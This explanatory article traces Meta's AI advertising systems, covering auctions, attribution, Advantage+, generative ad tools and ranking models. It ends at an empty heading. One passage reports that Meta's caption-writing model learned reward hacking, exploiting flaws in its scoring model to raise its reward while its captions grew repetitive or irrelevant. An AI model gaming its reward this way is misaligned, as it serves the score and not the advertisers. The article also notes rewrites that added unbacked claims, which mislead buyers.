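# Meta's end-to-end AI advertising tools, announced in June 2026

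## How advertising on Facebook and Instagram is bought, and what Meta announced

On 23 June 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced a set of AI tools for advertisers at Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's annual festival in France. According to Laguilles (2026), in *Meta launches AI tools for advertisers & businesses*, the tools cover ad creation, creator marketing (brands paying people with an online following to feature their products) and AI agents that talk to a business's customers in Meta's messaging apps. The main tool is a creative workspace, where "creative" means an ad's image or video, text and sound. Marketers can use it to see how past ads performed, generate new ones based on those results, and test them. Meta was still testing the workspace in June and planned a broader rollout in the following months, according to PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns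 $4.13 per dollar* (2026; the figure in the title is Meta's claim). Social Media Today reported that selected advertisers could already open it in Ads Manager, the website and app where advertisers set up, pay for and monitor campaigns. A hub for creator marketing was due later in 2026. More than a million businesses were already using the AI agents, by Meta's count.

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram usually buy ads through automated auctions rather than by reserving space. An advertiser tells Meta what result it wants, what that result is worth and whom to look for. It then competes with other advertisers in a separate auction for each chance to show an ad to a viewer. Meta's *Bidding* explains that the auction works the same way whether the ad comes from Facebook's own tools or from outside software that connects to them.

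### One campaign, from objective to conversion

A shop might sell a desk lamp for $48 that costs $28 to make and ship, leaving $20 per sale before advertising. To advertise the lamp, the owner opens Ads Manager, creates a campaign and chooses an objective, in this case sales. Meta's *Campaign structure* describes two levels below the campaign. The ad set holds the schedule, budget, bid and targeting, and the ad below it holds the creative. For years, this structure meant creating another ad set for every new audience. Meta tells developers to create one for each target audience, with its own bid. To try both students and people who work from home, the owner had to build two ad sets and decide how to split the money between them.

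A second setting, the optimization goal, steers delivery more than the objective does. It names the event that Meta's system should look for. Meta's *Bidding overview* compares two campaigns that differ only in this goal. Both have app installs as their objective and are billed by the impression, which is one showing of an ad to one person. With "reach" as the goal, a $10 bid buys about 1,000 daily unique views. With "app installs" as the goal, $10 is the price of a single install, and Facebook delivers the ad to people who are more likely to install the app. The lamp shop chooses purchases as its goal, so a purchase is its conversion, the action an advertiser pays to obtain. For another business, the conversion might be a sign-up.

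The advertiser next chooses an audience. According to a Facebook explainer that Social Media Today summarized, advertisers could select people by age and gender, by actions such as liking a Page or clicking on an ad, or from their own lists, such as customers' email addresses or visitors to their websites. Facebook could also use such a list to build a "lookalike" audience of people who share traits with the customers on it. The owner of the lamp shop might try one audience of each kind and compare the results after a week.

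Somebody then had to make the ad, which meant photographing the lamp and writing a headline and a caption, usually several times over, since Meta recommends more than one ad in each ad set. Advertisers cannot edit a creative in Meta's system after creating it, so even a new headline requires a new creative. Ads also wear out. A guide to bidding from Facebook (2017), as Meta was then called, advised advertisers whose ads were not getting shown to try different creatives, because they might have exhausted the original design. The owner therefore had to read the results, guess the reason for them, commission another picture, upload it, wait, and repeat the process. The creative workspace is Meta's attempt to automate this work, and TechRadar's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) reports that the company expects advertisers to move from making content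 to supplying product data and brand assets.

Last, the owner sets the bid, which is the most the shop will pay for a purchase. By 2017 Facebook had partly automated bidding. An advertiser could leave the bid to Facebook, cap it, or name a target cost for the system to aim for on average. Loomer (2025), an advertising practitioner, says bidding now happens in the background, with manual limits for advertisers who want more control. Meta still offers three such limits: a cap on the cost per result, a cap on the bid, and a minimum return on the money spent.

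The rest of the bidding is automated. A pacing system spreads the budget over the life of the campaign, and under the cheapest bidding option it does this by lowering bids. An advertiser with a cap of $10 may bid less than that in a given auction, lose some auctions it could have won, and still have money left for cheaper ones later in the day. When the ad wins, a person sees it. If that person then buys the lamp, code on the shop's website called the pixel reports the purchase to Meta, which uses the report in later predictions.

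Small advertisers have trouble with this last step because the system needs examples to make predictions. Facebook's 2017 guide told advertisers using a bid cap or a target cost to aim for at least 50 conversions a week in each ad set. A shop that sold fewer lamps than that should optimize for something more common, such as customers putting a lamp in the online basket. The guide also warned against changing the bid strategy several times in a short period, because the system might have to relearn whom to show the ads to and would perform worse in the meantime.

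In 2017, the person buying an ad chose its objective, audience, placement (where in Meta's apps it appears), schedule and budget, and often the bid. They also made all of the creative. Machine learning already handled prediction, the auction and pacing.

### The auction

Facebook's rule for picking the winner is short:

**total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality**

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants after seeing this ad. The 2017 guide calls the last term "user value", which includes the ad's quality, what happens after the click, how people have reacted to the ad or seem likely to react, and how often they have seen it. The explainer calls the term ad quality, which Facebook judges by whether people hide or report the ad and by faults such as sensational language. The ad with the highest total value wins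 the impression.

Suppose the lamp shop bids its full $20 for a purchase, and the system predicts a 1% chance that a certain viewer will buy. Its score is $20 × 0.01, or $0.20. A tea seller bids $12, but the system predicts a 2% chance that the same viewer will buy the tea, for a score of $0.24. If the two ads are of equal quality, the tea seller wins with the lower bid.

According to the 2017 guide, Facebook charges the winner only the value it displaced from the advertisers who lost. With one space and two bidders, that equals the loser's score, so the tea seller pays $0.20 for the impression. At one purchase in every 50 impressions, it spends $10 on advertising per sale, which is less than its bid of $12. This is why Facebook told advertisers that they gained nothing by bidding low. If the tea seller had bid $9, its score would have dropped to $0.18 and it would have lost the impression,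 even though the price was below the $12 per sale it was willing to pay.

Real auctions have many more bidders, but two are enough to follow what happens when a prediction or a creative changes. Quality is equal throughout:

| Case | Lamp shop's score | Tea seller's score | Winner pays per impression | Winner's cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.20 | **$0.24** | $0.20 | $10.00 |
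| The system predicts 1.5% for the tea; the true rate is 2% | **$0.20** | $0.18 | $0.18 | $18.00 |
| A new creative lifts the lamp's rate to 1.5% | **$0.30** | $0.24 | $0.24 | $16.00 |
| A new creative lifts the tea's rate to 3% | $0.20 | **$0.36** | $0.20 | $6.67 |

In the second case, the only problem is that the system underrates the tea, so the impression goes to the lamp shop, which pays $18 for each sale. Over a thousand such impressions, the error produces 10 lamp sales instead of 20 tea sales, and Meta collects $180 instead of $200. Better prediction does not always raise the price. If the system had been overrating the lamp, correcting the mistake would reduce what the tea seller pays to win. But better prediction does move impressions towards the ads that people act on, which is directly in Meta's interest.

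In the other two cases, the creative improves. With a better picture of the lamp, the shop wins an auction it used to lose, without raising its bid. The tea ad was already winning, and a better version leaves the price of the impression unchanged but cuts the cost of a sale by a third. Creative can affect both the predicted action rate and the ad quality in the formula, since Facebook's prediction models take account of an ad's content, and people who dislike an ad can hide or report it. If the lamp ad's quality were worth five cents more than the tea ad's, the lamp would win the original auction by a cent.

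### What the ads bring in

Advertisers usually measure success by return on ad spend, which is the revenue credited to ads divided by what the ads cost. Say the lamp shop spends $32 on an ad, and two people who saw it each buy a lamp. The credited revenue is $96, so the return on ad spend is 3. The two sales make a profit of $40 before advertising costs, so the shop seems to be $8 ahead.

But one of the two buyers had picked out the lamp a week earlier and would have ordered it that evening anyway. Only the $48 from the other sale is incremental revenue, meaning revenue that would not have come in without the ads. That is $1.50 for every dollar spent on ads. The shop spent $32 to gain one extra sale worth $20 to it, so it is $12 worse off than if it had not advertised.

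Crediting rules cannot separate customers persuaded by an ad from those who would have bought anyway. Last-click attribution, a common rule, credits the sale to the last ad the buyer clicked, but people who already mean to buy click on ads too. The auction may make the problem worse. The 2017 guide defines the estimated action rate as the probability that showing the ad "will lead to the desired result", which sounds like a measure of the ad's effect. The explainer defines it as the person's "likelihood of taking the advertiser's desired action", which is high for anyone who is about to buy anyway. The pixel reports a purchase in either case, and the models learn from those reports. A system that gets better at finding buyers will therefore probably also find more people who needed no persuading, and return on ad spend could then rise faster than incremental revenue.

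A randomized experiment avoids this problem. The shop, or Meta on its behalf, randomly splits 200,000 people who might see the ads into two equal groups. One group can see the ads as usual, while the other, the control group, never sees them. Because the split is random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would have bought a lamp anyway, so any sizeable difference in sales must come from the ads.

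Suppose the first group buys 500 lamps and the control group buys 400. The shop has spent $3,200 on ads, and its reports credit 200 of the 500 sales to them, for a return on ad spend of 3. The estimated effect of the ads is the difference between the groups, 100 lamps, which is $4,800 in incremental revenue, or $1.50 per dollar spent. The experiment has to compare the whole groups. Comparing people who saw the ad with people who did not would bring back the original problem, because the delivery system chose the viewers for their likelihood of buying.

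Even a clean experiment gives an estimate with a margin of error. With counts of this size, luck could easily account for some of the gap, and the true effect might be anywhere from about 40 to about 160 extra lamps. The shop needs 160 to cover the cost of its ads, so it has probably lost money, though it cannot be certain. Wider reach, a longer run or a bigger budget would narrow the range. Meta's *Split Testing* gives similar advice for a different kind of test, which advertisers can easily confuse with this one. In a split test, Meta divides an audience into groups that do not overlap and tries a different strategy on each, such as a different version of the creative. If both groups see ads, the result shows which version sold more, but not how many of those sales would have happened without ads. The result may also reflect differences between the viewers, because the delivery system picks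 them separately within each group and may find people who are more willing to buy for one version than for the other.

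## 2022 to 2025: automated buying and the first generated ads

In April 2021 Apple cut off part of the data that Meta's system learns from. A new iPhone rule, App Tracking Transparency, requires apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. HotHardware's *Facebook Claims It Will Take A $10B Revenue Hit* explains that an app without permission also loses access to the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognize the same device in different apps. If a Facebook user refuses and then buys a lamp from an advertiser's website, Meta may be unable to match the sale to the person who saw the ad.

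Hand-picked audiences depended on those matches. With fewer of them, a list of people who had visited the shop's website would shrink, and a lookalike audience built from that list would be based on fewer people. Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, told investors in February 2022 that targeting had become less accurate, which raised the cost of results, and that results had become harder to measure, according to MacTrast. The chief financial officer, David Wehner, forecast a loss "on the order of $10 billion" for 2022, roughly 9% of Meta's 2021 ad revenue of about $115 billion (Fortune, 2022). The estimate was Meta's own and came with disappointing results. MacRumors' *Apple's Privacy Measures to Cost Facebook $10 Billion in 2022* (2022) described Facebook as shifting the blame to Apple.

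Pooling audiences makes better use of the data that remains. Suppose Facebook used to match 180 lamp sales a week, 60 in each of three ad sets. That was more than the 50 a week per ad set that Facebook recommended for some bidding options. If a third of the matches disappear, each ad set has 40, below the recommended number. A single ad set covering all three audiences would still have 120.

### What Advantage+ took over

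Meta began grouping its automation tools under the name Advantage in March 2022. Parisi (2022), in *Meta Expands Advantage Program with AI-Powered Ad Tools*, called the programme an effort to limit the damage from Apple's privacy measures. Its product for online shops, Advantage+ shopping campaigns, opened to e-commerce and retail advertisers on 15 August 2022. In its instructions for developers, Meta compares the product with the usual manual set-up:

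| | Manual set-up | Advantage+ shopping campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Several campaigns | One campaign with one ad set |
| Targeting | Seven settings | One setting, the country |
| Budget | A fixed amount for each campaign | One budget that the system can move around |
| Creative combinations | Up to 50 | Up to 150 |

The lamp shop's owner no longer had to guess whether students or people working from home would buy more lamps. According to Social Media Today, the advertiser chose the dates and budget and uploaded the creative, and Meta's system did the rest. AdExchanger listed the creative among the things the product automated, but in 2022 that meant combining and adjusting finished pictures and words that the owner supplied. Five pictures, five headlines and six captions, for instance, can be combined in 150 ways.

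Advertisers kept one useful control. They could give Meta a list of their existing customers and cap the share of the budget spent on them. Meta warns that a low cap may raise the cost per conversion, which makes sense because past customers are often the easiest to sell to. But without a cap, a campaign may record cheap purchases that bring in little incremental revenue.

Meta's *Introducing New Automation Tools to Increase Sales and Drive Growth* (2022) reports that, in 15 A/B tests, the automated campaigns had a 12% lower cost per purchase than advertisers' usual ads. If the average order stays the same size, that equals a rise of about 14% in return on ad spend. By June 2025, Meta was claiming an average rise of 22%, according to PPC Land. The 2022 tests compared ads with other ads, so they don't measure how many buyers would have made a purchase without seeing one.

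Advertisers moved a lot of money into the product anyway. On its January 2025 earnings call, Meta said Advantage+ shopping campaigns had an annual revenue run rate above $20 billion, a figure that scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year (transcript in Steiner, 2025, *Zuckerberg says he's focused on growing Facebook's 'cultural influence'*). Meta's ad revenue for the previous quarter was $46.8 billion, so these campaigns brought in roughly a tenth of the total. Some of that money had presumably moved over from manual campaigns, so the run rate is a poor guide to how much extra Meta earned.

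On the same call, Meta said it was testing Advantage+ as the default setting for all campaigns aimed at sales, app installs or leads. By the end of June 2025 it had finished rolling this out for sales and app campaigns, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025).

### Generated backgrounds and borders

In October 2023, Meta began releasing tools that generate new ad material. *Generative AI features for ads coming to all advertisers* (2023) introduced three features in Ads Manager. Background generation puts new scenery behind a product, image expansion extends a picture's edges to fit another format, and the text variations feature rewrites the advertiser's caption. A small group of advertisers had been testing them since earlier that year in a programme called the AI Sandbox.

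The tools were free, and Meta promoted them partly as a way to save time. Sternlicht (2023), in *To generate ad revenue, Meta has a new job for its AI*, reported that marketers in tests had saved an average of five hours or more a week. In its own post, Meta claimed only that half of the early testers who answered a survey expected to save that much. Yu Yang Pei, an executive at the marketing agency AX10, told Sternlicht that tools this easy to use could lead advertisers to flood the market with ads that "might not look good".

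Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, a guide for developers, explains how to switch the features on but does not describe the image models behind them. Most image generators of the period used a method called diffusion. To put the lamp on a new background, a diffusion system typically goes through these steps:

1. One model labels every pixel in the photo as lamp or background. The resulting map, called a mask, marks the part of the picture to keep.
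2. The software replaces the background with random noise, like the static on an old television.
3. A second model removes a little of the noise. It has learned from a huge number of pictures with noise added to them, and it predicts what a clean picture containing these lamp pixels would look like. A written prompt, such as "oak desk by a window", can steer the prediction.
4. The model repeats this, often dozens of times, until the noise has turned into a desk and a window whose light and perspective roughly suit the lamp.
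5. The software may then paste the original lamp back on top and blend the edges.

Image expansion works in much the same way, except that the mask keeps the whole photo and the noise goes into the empty space around it. The model often has to generate much of the finished image. For example, a square picture 1,080 pixels wide needs another 840 rows of pixels to fill a vertical phone screen 1,920 pixels high, which is 44% of the finished image.

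Several of these steps can distort the lamp, because the model predicts what pictures usually look like and has no independent record of this one. If the mask misses the thin cord or the rim of a glass shade, the model paints over it. The model may also extend the lamp into the new background, adding a second arm or a wider base that joins on neatly. If the original photo cut off the base, image expansion has to make one up. Many diffusion models also work on a compressed version of the picture, so small lettering or a fine pattern can change even inside the area the mask protects, unless the software restores the original pixels. Even a perfect copy of the lamp can mislead buyers if the desk beneath it makes it look twice its real size.

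In its guide, Meta makes advertisers responsible for previewing generated material before they publish it, and does not guarantee that the results are accurate. An advertiser who dislikes a generated picture has to create the ad again with the feature off. Live ads that showed distorted images of products drew complaints in 2026.

The early background tool was also fairly limited. Retail TouchPoints' *Meta's New Generative AI Features Now Available to Advertisers* describes a test version that made backgrounds from written prompts. The version for outside software, described in Meta's guide, offers different colours or patterns, and only for ads that use a product catalogue and appear in the mobile feed.

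### Training a model to write ad text

Meta has published far more about the text tool. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the tool's language model on the results of past ads. All five authors are current or former Meta employees. An advertiser types a caption and the model suggests rewrites. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions of the text in one ad.

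The first model, released in November 2023, was a version of Llama 2 Chat, one of Meta's own language models. It had 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A model ten times larger rewrote existing ads according to instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten" or "make actionable", and the smaller model learned to imitate those rewrites. For a second version, the team added examples written by contractors. The larger model's rewrites tended to be more creative but contained more made-up details, while the contractors' were often better written but less varied.

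A sample in Meta's developer guide shows the problem of made-up details. The advertiser's original caption advertises a television at a "cheap price", and one suggested rewrite changes this to an "unbeatable price". An advertiser that cannot back up that claim has to notice the change itself.

Imitation also gives the model no information about which captions people click on. To supply it, Jiang and colleagues used older ads for which advertisers had written several captions themselves while keeping the picture, title and targeting the same. They included only English captions of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions. They paired the captions within each ad and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions) as the winner, which produced about 7 million pairs. They attribute the difference in clicks within a pair to the text, which is mostly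 reasonable, although, as in a split test, some of the difference may come from differences in who saw each caption.

The team used these pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any caption a score. The gap between two scores translates into a probability that caption A will get the higher click-through rate:

**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

Two captions with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring caption a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the actual winners get high probabilities. The researchers also tried predicting each caption's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar captions.

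On pairs it had not seen in training, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The low figure is partly due to noise in the data. If two captions have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and each is shown 2,000 times, they get 60 and 64 clicks on average, but the better caption will get fewer clicks about a third of the time by chance. Even a perfect judge of ad text would therefore often disagree with the recorded winner.

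The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a score and adjusts itself to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The language model took captions from a set of about 5.5 million written by people and produced new variations, which the reward model scored. Training aimed to maximize this quantity:

**reward score − β × distance from the reference model − α × length of the text**

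The distance term discourages strange text by penalizing the model when its word choices drift from those of a fixed reference model. The researchers added the length term because the model tended to write captions that were too long. The constants β and α set the strength of the two penalties.

Even with the penalties, the captions eventually became repetitive or irrelevant while the reward score kept rising, because the model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, a problem known as reward hacking. To deal with this, Jiang and colleagues used a small number of human ratings and another reward model, trained on different data, to choose a saved version of the model, which they named AdLlama. It learned only from stored results of ads written by people, and the researchers suggest training it on the performance of its own ads next.

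The researchers tested AdLlama against the second imitation model from 16 February to 25 April 2024. The experiment covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States and about 640,000 ad variations. They randomly assigned each advertiser one of the two models, then compared clicks in Facebook's mobile feed on ads meant to prompt an immediate action, such as a purchase or sign-up.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% instead of 3.1%. If the two models were equally good, a difference this large would appear about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction, since the standard error in the paper implies a 95% range from under 1% to about 13%. The 6.7% estimate adjusts for differences between advertisers, such as their earlier click-through rates. Without that adjustment, the rates were 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04%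 without it, a gain of about 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations, 19.9 on average against 16.8, although the number of ads stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But more variations also give Meta's delivery system more captions to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may come from having more text rather than better text. The experiment does not separate these two effects. It also does not compare AI with human writers, since both groups had an AI tool.

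Jiang and colleagues did not measure sales, though they call the gain a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. They acknowledge that they used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a reliable signal. If 3% of viewers click on the lamp ad and 3% of those people buy, 2,000 impressions bring 60 clicks but only about two sales, too few to show which of two captions works better.

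An ad can also get more clicks without bringing in more sales. Over 10,000 impressions, a rise in click-through rate from 3.1% to 3.3% brings the shop 20 more visitors. They might buy at the same rate as everyone else, or they might have clicked because of the words "unbeatable price" and left when they saw that the lamp cost $48. Sales could even fall if the new caption puts off people who would have paid $48. Meta would have needed to track purchases to measure the effect on sales.

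### Brand tools, video and adoption

In its 2023 announcement, Meta acknowledged that it still had work to do to match each brand's voice and visual style. At Cannes Lions on 17 June 2025, it presented new text and image tools for this purpose. PPC Land reported that they could use a brand's logo, colours, fonts and tone, drawing on its website, earlier ads and product information from services such as Shopify. Brand memory, announced a year later, extends the idea. A generated ad for the lamp shop could now carry the right logo and typeface but might still show the wrong lamp.

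Meta also presented a tool that turns product photos into a video with several scenes, music and text. It accepts up to 20 photos, according to EMARKETER's *Meta launches 11 new AI ad tools at Cannes Lions 2025*. EMARKETER described the tool as already rolled out, but Storyboard18's *Meta launches next era of Gen AI features for advertisers and agencies* and PPC Land said it was still in testing. Meta already had a simpler tool, released in October 2024, that animates a still image. By January 2025, hundreds of thousands of advertisers were using it every month.

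Meta's figures for total use begin in July 2024, when its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that more than 1 million advertisers had used at least one generative feature in the past month, according to AdExchanger's *Meta's Revenue Popped 22% YOY In Q2*. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said on the same call that advertisers would eventually need to supply only an objective and a budget. In October, Meta (2024) again counted more than a million advertisers in a month, who had made more than 15 million ads. It also estimated that businesses using image generation were getting 7% more conversions, as Mobile World Live reported. Businesses that adopt a new tool early may differ from the rest in other ways, so the tool may not account for the whole difference.

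By January 2025 the number of advertisers using the tools had passed 4 million. Li presented this as growth from 1 million in six months, but the 2024 figures covered a single month and she gave no period for the new one, so part of the increase could come from a change in how Meta counted. In July 2025 Meta reported that nearly 2 million advertisers were using its video features. That figure excludes text and still images, so it does not mean that overall use had fallen. The overall count had passed 8 million by April 2026, according to PPC Land, and most of those advertisers were small or medium-sized businesses.

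These counts treat a shop that accepted one suggested caption the same as a shop that generated all its pictures. Revenue would be a better measure of how much advertisers rely on the tools. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that a "meaningful percent" of Meta's ad revenue came from campaigns using a generative feature, but did not give the percentage.

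## 2023 to 2026: the models that choose which ad each person sees

Generating more ads helps only if Meta can tell who should see each one. Suppose the lamp shop has two pictures, one of the lamp in a student's bedroom and one of it in a home office. Half the viewers are students and half work from home. Each picture sells lamps to 1.5% of the people it suits and 0.5% of the others. Over 10,000 impressions, sales depend on how the system assigns the pictures:

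| How the system assigns the pictures | Lamps sold |
|---|---|
| The same picture for everyone | 100 |
| At random | 100 |
| The right picture 60% of the time | 110 |
| Always the right picture | 150 |

The extra picture helps only if the system can guess better than chance which picture to show each person, and the same would be true with 100 pictures. The shop could not afford to find out by trial and error. At a 1% purchase rate, collecting 50 sales for each of 100 pictures would take 500,000 impressions, which would cost $100,000 at 20 cents each. The system therefore has to predict how a new picture will do from its content and from the results of similar ads.

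Meta chooses ads in two steps, retrieval and ranking. According to Meta (2024), retrieval cuts tens of millions of ads down to a few thousand. Ranking then predicts how one person will respond to each remaining ad, and the auction uses that prediction as the estimated action rate. Ranking scores only the ads that retrieval keeps, so even a good picture can be dropped before it is scored.

### Lattice: merging the ranking models

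According to Meta (2023), the company used to train hundreds of ad models separately, each for its own goal. A model that predicted purchases from Instagram Stories might therefore learn nothing from purchases in Reels. Lattice, announced in May 2023, replaced many of these models with fewer, larger ones that predict several outcomes in several places at once. This was also useful because Meta had less detailed data than before, and a model with few examples from one part of Instagram could learn from examples in another.

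Merging models can also make their predictions less accurate. *Meta Lattice* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes combining two models that predicted clicks in different parts of Meta's apps. Simply pooling the data reduced the prediction error by 0.36% in one part but increased it by 0.15% in the other. Adding a training term that encourages consistent predictions reduced the error in both, by 0.46% and 0.13%. The merged model needed about a third less computation than the original pair.

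Purchases are also hard to learn from because they often come long after the ad. If Meta trains a model on results from the first 90 minutes, it counts a person who buys the lamp that evening as a non-buyer. If it waits a full day, the model always learns from data that is a day old. Lattice randomly assigns each impression to one of these waiting periods and trains a shared model with a separate output for each. To rank live ads, Meta uses only the output for the longest period, which has the most complete record of purchases, but the shared part of the model has also learned from the fresher data.

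In early results on Instagram, ads quality improved by about 8%. In their later paper, Luo and colleagues compared Lattice with the old system of separate models and reported up to 6% more conversions and a 10% gain in "revenue-driving top-line metrics". Lattice also used 20% less computing capacity.

### Andromeda: a better shortlist

In December 2024, Meta introduced Andromeda, a new retrieval system, citing the expected growth in AI-generated creative as one reason. The previous system relied on disconnected models and many hand-written rules, which limited how far Meta could tailor the shortlist of ads to each person.

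Andromeda arranges ads in a tree. It learns the groups in training, and they need not have names, but one branch might hold home goods and a smaller branch within it desk lamps. If 10 million ads were divided into 100 branches, each with 100 smaller branches of 1,000 ads, the system could score the 100 branches and keep the best ten. It could then score the 1,000 smaller branches inside those, keep the best ten again, and score the 10,000 ads that remain. That makes 11,100 scores instead of 10 million. Scoring fewer items lets Meta use a far larger model, and the company says Andromeda's design allows 10,000 times the capacity.

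The system can miss a good ad in a branch it never opens. Meta trains the tree and the prediction model together to reduce such misses. It reported a 6% rise in recall, which is the share of worthwhile ads that survive retrieval, and 8% better ads quality on "selected segments". Meta does not define those segments in its post, but it says Andromeda uses more complex models for ads in high-value segments, so the system may assess a small shop's hundred pictures more crudely than a large retailer's.

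### GEM: a large model that teaches smaller ones

Larger models tend to predict better, but a ranking model must run in a fraction of a second. Meta gets around this limit by using a large model, GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model), to train smaller ones. GEM does not make ads, despite its name.

Meta (2025) explains that GEM trains on the content of ads and on people's activity across Meta's apps. Meta then uses GEM's predictions to train hundreds of smaller models that rank ads live. If a viewer ignores the lamp ad, the record shows only that there was no sale, but GEM might estimate that this viewer had a 2% chance of buying, which is far more informative. GEM's estimates can be out of date by the time a smaller model uses them, so another component adjusts them to fit recent results.

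By August 2026, Meta was training GEM on several thousand GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and had quadrupled the computation in a year, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). GEM has trillions of parameters. Nearly all of them are in lookup tables, which store a list of numbers for each user, ad or other item, while the network that does the calculating has billions of parameters.

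Meta reported that GEM raised ad conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025. AdExchanger's *Meta Crushed Q2 Ad Revenue* credited the same figures to Andromeda. The confusion is understandable because Zuckerberg's phrase on the earnings call, "new AI-powered recommendation model for ads", could describe either system (quoted in PPC Land's *Meta posts 22% advertising revenue growth to $46.6B*).

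Part of GEM's advantage comes from using the order of people's actions. Meta's older models used thousands of hand-designed signals, and Meta's *Sequence learning* (2024) explains that those models could not account for order. A simple count of views and purchases would be the same for two people who each looked at lamps and bought a desk. But the one who bought the desk first may want a lamp for it, while the one who looked at lamps, gave up and later bought a desk probably does not.

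*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses long histories of people's actions without slowing down ad ranking. When a person does something important, usually a conversion, a large background model processes their history and compresses it into 2,048 numbers. The live ranking model looks up those numbers and combines them with the person's recent actions and the details of each candidate ad. The background model uses more than 45 times as much computation on the history as the live model does.

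The researchers also found that when a history had room for 1,000 actions, an even split between ads viewed and conversions gave better predictions than either kind alone. Conversions are more informative about a person, but they are so rare that a list of 1,000 goes back a long way.

In A/B tests, the system raised conversions on Facebook Feed and Reels by 4.3%, although the measured improvement in prediction was only about 0.25%. Xiong and colleagues measure prediction by normalized entropy, where lower is better:

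**normalized entropy = the model's average error ÷ the average error from always guessing the overall rate**

The error for each impression is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. A small improvement in this measure can bring a large rise in sales, as in the example of the shop's two pictures. A model that always predicts the 1% average scores exactly 1. A model that predicts the true rates, 1.5% for a good match and 0.5% for a bad one, scores about 0.976, which is 2.4% better, but using it to assign the pictures raises sales by 50%.

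Xiong and colleagues say their system is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, less than a 4.3% rise in conversions might suggest. Even a gain of $1 billion would be a 4.3% rise in revenue only if Facebook Feed and Reels together brought in about $23 billion a year, roughly a tenth of Meta's ad revenue. They very probably bring in more, which would mean that revenue grew by a smaller percentage than conversions. One possible explanation is that, in Meta's ad auction, a better-matched ad can bring its advertiser more sales without raising the price of the impression.

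### The Adaptive Ranking Model: a large model that works live

GEM works in the background, but in the last quarter of 2025 Meta began using a very large model, the Adaptive Ranking Model, to rank ads on Instagram while people wait. Meta (2026) puts its size at about a trillion parameters. One of the two models in the Lattice merger test already had 1.33 trillion, so the bigger change is in how much calculation Meta can fit into roughly a tenth of a second.

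Older models processed every pairing of a person and an ad from scratch, so with 1,000 candidate ads, they processed the same person's history 1,000 times. The new model processes that history once and uses the result for all the candidates. Meta also now matches the model's complexity to the person's context and likely intent, instead of using the same model for every request. The lookup tables are approaching a terabyte, too much for one chip's memory, so Meta splits them across several chips.

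Meta reported 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click-through rate on Instagram "for targeted users", a phrase it does not explain. If these are the users whose requests go to the largest model, the average gain across Instagram is smaller. In early 2026 Meta extended the model to conversions outside its own apps, such as purchases on the lamp shop's website. The conversion rate rose by 1.6%, according to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains*.

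### The Generative Recommender: predicting the ad itself

All these systems score candidate ads. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 29 July, Susan Li announced a different approach, the Meta Generative Recommender. She said that language models now use the content of the ads and a person's interests to pick the ad that suits that person best.

Under the older method, the system combines the lamp ad with a viewer's data and predicts, say, a 1.2% chance of a purchase. It does the same for the tea ad and every other candidate, then compares the numbers. A generative recommender starts with the person and predicts which ad should come next, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Li did not describe the design of Meta's model, but researchers commonly build such systems like this:

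1. Software gives every ad a short code based on its content, so that similar ads have similar codes. All desk lamps might start with the same two symbols.
2. The model takes in a person's recent activity as a sequence, as a language model takes in a sentence.
3. It predicts the first symbol of a suitable ad's code, then the next symbol given the first, and keeps several promising codes as it goes.
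4. The system looks up the ads that have those codes and passes them on.

The model never has to score every ad. It can also draw on general knowledge from its training text. A person who has been watching videos about starting university may never have clicked on a lamp, but a language model can connect student rooms with desks and desks with lamps. However, ad systems identify everything by ID numbers, which have no meaning for a language model. *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026) describes one solution, in which the language model predicts advertisers by name and another component converts the names into IDs.

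Meta had said in 2024 that it expected Andromeda to move towards this kind of step-by-step prediction. In *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a generative system using this approach raised ad revenue at the Chinese video company Kuaishou by up to 4.2% compared with the company's existing system.

Meta's own results are more tentative. By July, Meta had put its first generative model into retrieval, and Li reported "notable improvements" there but gave no figure. Early pilots that used language models to understand people's preferences raised app-event conversions (actions inside an advertiser's app) by 1% on Instagram. Meta presumably still scores the shortlist during ranking, since the auction needs an estimated action rate for each ad.

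On the call, Li attributed a 15.7% rise in conversions on Facebook, along with an 8.3% rise in ad clicks, to better models of users' interests combined with GEM and sequence learning. She presented that work as a separate advance from the Generative Recommender, and PPC Land reported it that way. The transcript does not support two other accounts of the call. Common Thread Collective's *Meta's Generative Recommender Is Live* credits the Generative Recommender with the 15.7% rise, a much larger gain than the transcript gives it, and a summary by VectorShift treats it and GEM as the same system.

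### Why the gains do not add up

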